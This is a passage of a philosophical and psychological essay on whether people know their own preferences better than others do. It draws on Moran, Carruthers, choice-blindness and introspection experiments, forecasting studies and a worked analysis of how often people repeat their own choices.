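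Moran describes a patient in psychoanalysis who has lost this authority. The evidence convinces her that she feels betrayed by someone, but when she asks herself whether this person did betray her, she thinks not. She may be right about her feeling, but she knows about it only as she might know about someone else's, and her view of what happened doesn't affect it. Moran suggests that first-person authority may be less about a person knowing best than about the fact that "it is his business what he thinks about something", meaning that he is responsible for his attitudes, not just that others should leave him alone. The philosopher Matthew Parrott similarly argues that we defer to people about their own attitudes because they can form them by judging what attitudes they ought to have, not because they are expert witnesses.

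If Moran is right, the first premise is at best incomplete. When Mira chose mint, she wasn't describing an existing preference, so her colleague could not have corrected her by pointing to earlier evidence. But people can't settle all their desires by deciding. Moran distinguishes desires that depend on reasons, such as wanting to learn French, from desires that come over us, such as hunger. He thinks we mostly act on the first kind, but Mira's desire for chocolate on the day may be more like hunger. She could judge that the apple is better and still want the chocolate just as much.

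Whether her avowal makes it true that she prefers the apple then depends on what a preference is. If a preference is an overall evaluation, as Hausman thinks, she may have made it true by judging the apple better. If it is a disposition to choose, she hasn't, because she will still take the chocolate.

Even a decision can involve a mistake about oneself. Moran discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who announces that he is going to bed at midnight. He is stating an intention, not predicting from evidence, but his friends may know that he never keeps such resolutions. He can't reasonably agree with them and still insist that he is going to bed at midnight. Similarly, if Mira says on Monday that she has decided in favour of apples, her friends can point to what she did last Friday.

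### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies that people have any special way of knowing their own attitudes. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that we know them by applying to ourselves the ability we use to understand other people. According to his Interpretive Sensory-Access theory (Carruthers, 2011), a single mental faculty gives us all our knowledge of beliefs, wants and similar attitudes, both our own and other people's.

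On this theory, Mira's statement that she prefers the apple is a conclusion from evidence. The evidence might include her past orders, a mental image of an apple or some words that ran through her head. She interprets it so quickly that she doesn't notice doing so, and it seems to her that she simply knows. She usually has more evidence than her friends, who can't see her mental images and aren't always with her, but the difference is only one of degree. A reviewer of Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls him the heir of Gilbert Ryle, who thought that people learn about themselves in principle just as they learn about others. Davidson thought Ryle was wrong to deny the difference between the two cases.

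Few people would deny that we sometimes interpret ourselves, as Emma did. Carruthers says that he and another philosopher, Georges Rey, disagree about whether we *always* do so when we ascribe attitudes to ourselves. Carruthers argues that we do, based on experiments from across cognitive science. If he is right, Emma also had to interpret herself to know that the news upset her, and Wright loses his starting point. But the argument for graded authority needs only the weaker claim that people interpret themselves on the questions where others might know better.

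Carruthers's theory concerns how Mira knows what she wants, while Moran is mainly interested in her part in forming what she wants, so Carruthers's theory doesn't refute Moran's. Mira could decide on the apple and then have to interpret herself to know that she had decided. She would then have constitutive authority but could still misread her own decision.

### When avowals conflict

Suppose Mira says on Monday that she prefers the apple and on Friday that she prefers the chocolate, and is equally sincere both times. If her preference stayed the same, one of these statements was false. If she goes on like this every week, she will be right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

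Mira's conflicting avowals weaken her claim to know what she prefers, but they don't strengthen Ana's. Ana says "apple" every time, so she is either always right or always wrong. If Mira's preference changes during the week, she may be right every time. Her conflicting avowals count against her epistemic authority only to the extent that we have reason to think her preference didn't change. They give us no reason to doubt her when she says she likes both snacks better than the bun.

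If authority is constitutive, it is hard to say which avowal counts. If the latest one always does, Mira prefers the apple on Monday and the chocolate on Friday, and neither avowal is mistaken. If an avowal counts only when she has made up her mind, Monday's may not count, because someone who says "apple" while fully expecting to say "chocolate" on Friday doesn't seem to have made up her mind. The Default View lets us override an avowal if that makes better sense of Mira, but this doesn't help much either, because Ana would override Friday's avowal and Ben would override Monday's.

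Inconsistency leaves Mira's decision authority largely unaffected. When she orders a snack, the canteen doesn't check whether she said something different last week or make her prove that she knows her own mind. A problem arises only when she gives conflicting instructions for the same occasion, for example if she tells the canteen on Monday to refuse her chocolate on Friday, then asks for it on Friday. The canteen has to overrule one of her instructions, and her right to decide doesn't determine which. It needs a further rule, such as that the latest instruction wins unless she has agreed to be bound by an earlier one. The smokers in the Philippines avoided this problem because their contract made smoking more expensive but didn't authorise anyone to take away their cigarettes.

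### Claims to be more rational

In an online essay, a therapist who has worked with many people in communities that prize rationality argues against people who say they should overrule someone because they are more rational than she is. In one of his examples, Ash sees an ice cream shop and wants to stop. Bryce objects that ice cream is fattening and that the money could buy malaria nets. Ash accepts this but still wants the ice cream, and Bryce calls that stupid.

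The therapist replies that a want is a feeling, not a belief, so it can't be false. An action can be irrational, but a critic first has to show that he understands the person's goals and knows something she doesn't about how to achieve them. Her preferences also count even if she can't explain them. Wanting a partner to sometimes wash the dishes is not irrational, even if the partner earns five times as much. But if she concludes that a partner who won't wash up doesn't love her, that is a belief, and it may be false.

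The essay makes a good case that being clever doesn't entitle Bryce to choose Ash's dessert, but it doesn't show that people always know what they want. People can have false beliefs about their wants, even if the wants themselves can't be false. The therapist concedes that some people are out of touch with their feelings, and that people sometimes say they want things they only think they should want. So Bryce could in principle know better than Ash what Ash wants, but he would need evidence about Ash, which facts about sugar or malaria nets don't provide.

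Several commenters replied that wants can change and that people can shape them. Someone may dislike ice cream flavoured with pu-erh tea at first and enjoy it after a few tries, or come to like whatever is fashionable among their friends. After moving to a new city, one commenter is careful about buying ice cream on the way home, because doing it once could lead to doing it dozens of times. This commenter sees the choice as one between many ice creams and none. The therapist agreed that wants change over time, but pointed out that someone enjoying a pizza cannot decide to dislike the taste.

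Ash may have good reasons to try to want ice cream less, and Bryce may offer some, but that doesn't entitle Bryce to change what Ash wants without Ash's agreement. If Bryce sneers at ice cream until Ash no longer wants any, Ash will be telling the truth when turning it down, and Bryce can point out that they now agree. An observer who checked only whether Ash's statement was true would find nothing wrong.

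Another commenter asked what we would think if Ash wanted methamphetamine instead of ice cream. Bryce would then look like a good friend, and most people would probably let him do more to stop Ash. They would be limiting Ash's authority to decide because of the harm, while still accepting that Ash knows exactly what Ash wants.

A harder case is an adviser whose recommendations keep turning out well although we can't follow his reasons. As one commenter noted, he may just be bad at explaining himself. But someone who wanted to exploit us could also give good advice until we stopped checking it, and then mix in advice that served himself. The adviser's record is a good reason to take his opinion seriously, even about what we want, but letting him decide for us would be risky.

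## When others know a person's preferences better

Psychologists have tested whether people can explain their choices, whether they can predict how they will feel, and whether their friends describe them more accurately than they describe themselves. These experiments give only indirect evidence about whether other people often know what someone wants better than she does, because a direct test would require the experimenter to know her preferences already.

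### Explaining a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position. When he asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

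People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The two versions moved readers about equally, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more powerful.

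Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing what caused it. If so, an outsider should be able to explain those choices equally well. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had people read a portfolio about a woman and judge her on several qualities. They varied the facts in the portfolio and compared each fact's actual effect on the judgements with the effect readers thought it had. The correlation between the two was 0.94 for judgements of her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much readers liked her. Observers who had never seen the portfolio, and only guessed how such facts would affect them, were about as accurate as the readers on every judgement.

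These results have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. Critics later reanalysed the portfolio experiment with different statistics and concluded that the readers had some access to the causes of their judgements.

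Even if we accept the results, they concern people's reasons for their preferences rather than the preferences themselves. A shopper who says she likes the right-hand stockings for their fine weave is wrong about why she likes them, but she may well like them best. Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows more than an observer does about her own emotions, evaluations and plans, and deny only that she can observe the processes that produce them.

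Being wrong about one's reasons can still cause trouble. If the seller rearranges the stockings, the shopper will expect to choose the same pair again, and she will probably be wrong. Because she doesn't know that position influences her, she also can't decide whether she is happy to let it. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would require that decision before deferring to her choice.

### Defending a choice one did not make

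Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had never made. Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

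Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when counting swaps they claimed afterwards to have noticed. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for faces they had chosen. Some praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others described the face they had originally picked. For example, one man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

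The effect extends beyond photographs. In an experiment reported by Hall (2010), people chose between two tastes or two smells, and the researchers secretly switched the containers' contents. People detected at most a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people fail to notice such changes even when researchers account for their attention and engagement in the task.

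These people may still have known what they preferred. A participant who pointed to one face may have preferred it, then forgotten which one it was or trusted the experimenter to hand over the right card. Or she may have liked the two almost equally, so that getting the wrong one hardly mattered. Mira knows apples and chocolate well, and would presumably notice if someone swapped them.

The experiments are stronger evidence about explanations. If people can defend a choice they didn't make as fluently as one they did, an observer learns little about their preferences from a fluent defence. When Mira says "apple" and adds that she loves the crunch, the observer should be hardly more confident that she prefers the apple than if she had only said "apple".

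### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking people to explain a preference can also change it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and were unexpectedly offered one to take home, which they chose while nobody was watching.

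Of the women who had written about their studies, 95% took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had given reasons. The researchers telephoned the women about 25 days later and asked, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, although they had rated their chosen posters just as highly at the start.

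Wilson and colleagues suggest that the attractions of a humorous poster are easier to put into words than those of a Monet. On their account, the women wrote down the reasons they could express, adopted the attitude those reasons implied, and chose accordingly. Over the following weeks they forgot their reasons and went back to their usual taste. This would explain why someone might regret taking a humorous poster. It explains less well why women who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also somewhat less satisfied than those who hadn't given reasons. The groups were too small to settle this, since the researchers reached only six women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster.

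An earlier study, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), found that students who analysed why they liked various strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who didn't. But a student who disagrees with the experts may like different jams. The poster experiment avoids this objection by comparing each woman's choice with her own later satisfaction.

An observer who wants to know which snack Mira prefers might therefore do better not to ask her why. Wilson and colleagues report that people who concentrate on their feelings without trying to explain them don't change their attitudes in this way. The effect was concentrated among women who had taken few art courses, so Mira's long experience of both snacks may protect her from it.

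### Forecasting enjoyment

People often choose between things they haven't tried, so they have to predict how much they will enjoy them. In one experiment in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009), 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. They predicted more accurately when they knew only how another woman had felt about meeting the same man than when they had information about the man himself. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to an evaluation by a peer, had a similar result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* puts the improvement at 30 to 60%.

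Most people expected the opposite. After their dates, 75% of the women thought that information about the man would have helped them forecast more accurately. *Extreme updating*, a forum post about the study, points out that this belief is mistaken only if people know how little the information contains. Someone who imagines a full description of the man could reasonably prefer it to a stranger's rating. The poster withdrew this objection to the first experiment on learning that the women answered after the date, but maintained it for the second, where separate judges compared the two kinds of information, apparently without seeing them. One commenter suggested that hearing another woman's opinion may also influence how much someone enjoys the date, which would make that opinion a more accurate forecast.

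More fundamentally, the stranger told each woman something about the *man*, and the woman made her own forecast, so we shouldn't conclude that the stranger knew her better than she knew herself. One woman's report will help another if some men are good company for almost everyone, but it would help much less if the women had very different tastes. The experiment therefore shows that people undervalue a useful kind of evidence, and that they can improve their own forecasts by learning to use it. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe another way to improve forecasts. People tend to misjudge how strongly illness would affect their happiness, but exercises that drew their attention to how people adapt reduced the error.

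### What friends see

In *Who Knows What About a Person* (Vazire, 2010), 165 people rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. Vazire predicted that people would be the best judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, and that others would judge them better on traits that people badly want to have or to avoid, such as intelligence.

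The results largely fitted this model. People rated their own anxiety more accurately than their friends or strangers did, because people can hide their nerves. But in an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks were almost unrelated to reality. Some flattered themselves, but others rated themselves too low. Friends and relatives often gave people higher ratings than they gave themselves, but still rated the cleverest and best-looking people highest.

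A later test found modest effects and gave the model more limited support. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, tracked 87 people for two days with a portable recorder and compared the recordings with self-ratings and with ratings by acquaintances and strangers.

These findings are about personality traits, so applying them to Mira's preferences takes a further step. Her craving for chocolate is like anxiety in that she can feel it and others can only guess at it. But whether she "really" prefers the apple may matter to her image of herself as a sensible person, which would make the question more like one about intelligence. Under Vazire's model, Mira has the advantage of feeling the craving, and her friends have the advantage of not having her self-image to protect, but the model doesn't specify which advantage is larger.

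### Where a person is the better judge

A person has an advantage when the answer depends on evidence that only she has. She loses it when her private evidence doesn't contain the answer, or when she cares too much what the answer is. Here is how this might apply to some questions about Mira:

| Question | Better placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is she enjoying the chocolate now? | Mira | She can taste it, and others can only watch her face |
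| Is she leaving the apple for a colleague? | Mira | She knows what she intends |
| Will she enjoy a snack she has never tried? | Often someone who has tried it | Imagining a taste is a poor substitute for having tasted it |
| Does she take the chocolate because it is next to the till? | Someone who has tried moving it | She can't observe what causes her choice |
| Is she disciplined about food? | Perhaps a close friend | She wants the answer to be yes |

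Repeated experience can give Mira back the advantage. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who knows he always hates it when strangers slap him on the back, and who can therefore explain his irritation better than an observer who doesn't know this. Likewise, after many Fridays, Mira should be able to predict how much she will enjoy the chocolate without asking anybody.

But experience helps only if people can learn from it. Nisbett and Wilson describe insomniacs who blamed stress for their sleeplessness and overlooked smaller causes, such as an overheated room or a cigarette at bedtime. Even thousands of nights of experience were unlikely to change their minds, because someone who slept well during the most stressful week of his life could conclude that the stress had exhausted him.

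"Does Mira prefer the apple?" is harder to place in the table because it can mean two things. If it means "which snack attracts her more at this moment?", Mira is clearly the best judge. If it means "which would she choose without the influence of the display?", she has to know what causes her choices, and her private evidence may be of little use. People who argue about whether she knows her own preferences may be answering different questions.

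### How often people repeat their own answers

Friends and statistical models can also compete with a person at predicting her choices. To judge how well they do, we need to know how often she would make the same choice twice. One of Tversky's subjects chose gamble a over gamble b in 15 of 20 trials. If each choice was an independent draw with a probability of 0.75, the chance that any two of them match is

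0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

One of the subject's choices correctly predicts another only 62.5% of the time, which is the subject's repeat rate. A model that predicted 70% of these choices would therefore do better than someone who relied on one of the subject's own choices. Even someone who knows everything about an unstable preference will often fail to predict the next choice, so it is unfair to measure a model against a perfect score.

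The repeat rate is a yardstick and not an upper limit. An observer who guessed "a" every time would be right in 75% of trials. In general, if someone picks the more common of two answers with probability p, then

repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)², and best fixed guess = p.

The fixed guess is right more often than the person repeats her answer, unless p is exactly ½ or 1, when the two rates are equal. So a model that has learned only which answer she usually gives can predict her next answer better than her previous answer does.

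A colleague can forecast a person's choices better than the person does, even without any extra information. Suppose a canteen customer takes the chocolate on 80% of Fridays and the apple on the rest, with no detectable pattern. He knows this and forecasts "chocolate" four weeks in five and "apple" otherwise. Because the weeks he picks for "apple" are unrelated to what he later does, he will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A colleague who forecasts "chocolate" every week will be right 80% of the time.

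The repeat rate also depends on when someone asks the question again. Mira's Monday orders always match each other, and so do her Friday orders, but her Monday orders never match her Friday ones. Suppose a model trained on her Monday orders gets every Friday wrong. It looks hopeless compared with her 100% repeat rate on Mondays, but it predicts her Friday orders exactly as well as her own Monday orders do. A fair comparison must use the same interval and setting for the model and for Mira.

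A high repeat rate also doesn't show that someone's answers are true. She may remember what she said last time, which is why Tversky mixed other gambles in with the ones he was testing. She may also repeat a mistaken belief about herself as reliably as a correct one. And a model that matches her repeat rate may still predict her choices less well than she does, because she knows things that can't be inferred from her past answers, such as that she is seeing the dentist on Friday and won't want anything sweet. To compare the model with her, researchers need her forecasts as well as her repeated answers.

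### Predicting choices and knowing preferences

Suppose that Mira forecasts every Monday that she will stick to the apple this time, and her sister forecasts that she will take the chocolate. After ten weeks the sister has been right ten times and Mira has never been right. The sister might argue as follows:

1. I predict Mira's choices better than she does.
2. Mira chooses what she prefers.
3. So I know better than Mira what she prefers.

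Nobody can dispute the first premise, but Ana denies the second. If Mira wants the apple and gives in to temptation, her sister has correctly predicted ten mistakes. Mira was wrong about what she would do, but she may have been right about what she wanted. Similarly, most of the Filipino smokers who staked money on quitting failed to quit, which shows that they were poor at carrying out their plan, not that they never wanted to quit.

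Someone can predict a person's behaviour perfectly without knowing what she prefers. Ana and Ben always correctly predict that Mira will order the apple on Monday and take the chocolate on Friday, but they disagree about which snack she prefers, so at least one of them is wrong about her preference. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, correctly predicting what she would do in new situations wouldn't be enough to determine her preference either.

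The sister's argument works better when mistakes are unlikely. If she predicts that Mira will never take the stale bun, and Mira knows the options and feels no temptation either way, her sister can reasonably infer that Mira prefers the other snacks. But in that case Mira can make the same prediction, so her sister has no advantage.

Predictions about something other than choices may tell us more. Suppose Mira's sister has noticed that Mira leaves most of her apples half eaten, is cheerful for an hour after eating chocolate, and never mentions regretting it. Suppose also that Mira hasn't noticed any of this and believes that she enjoys apples and feels guilty about chocolate. Her sister then has evidence that Mira lacks about what Mira enjoys and regrets, and could reasonably claim to know better than Mira which snack gives Mira more pleasure. To conclude that Mira *prefers* the chocolate,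 her sister would also have to assume that pleasure matters more to Mira than health does, and Mira may still know something about this that her sister doesn't.
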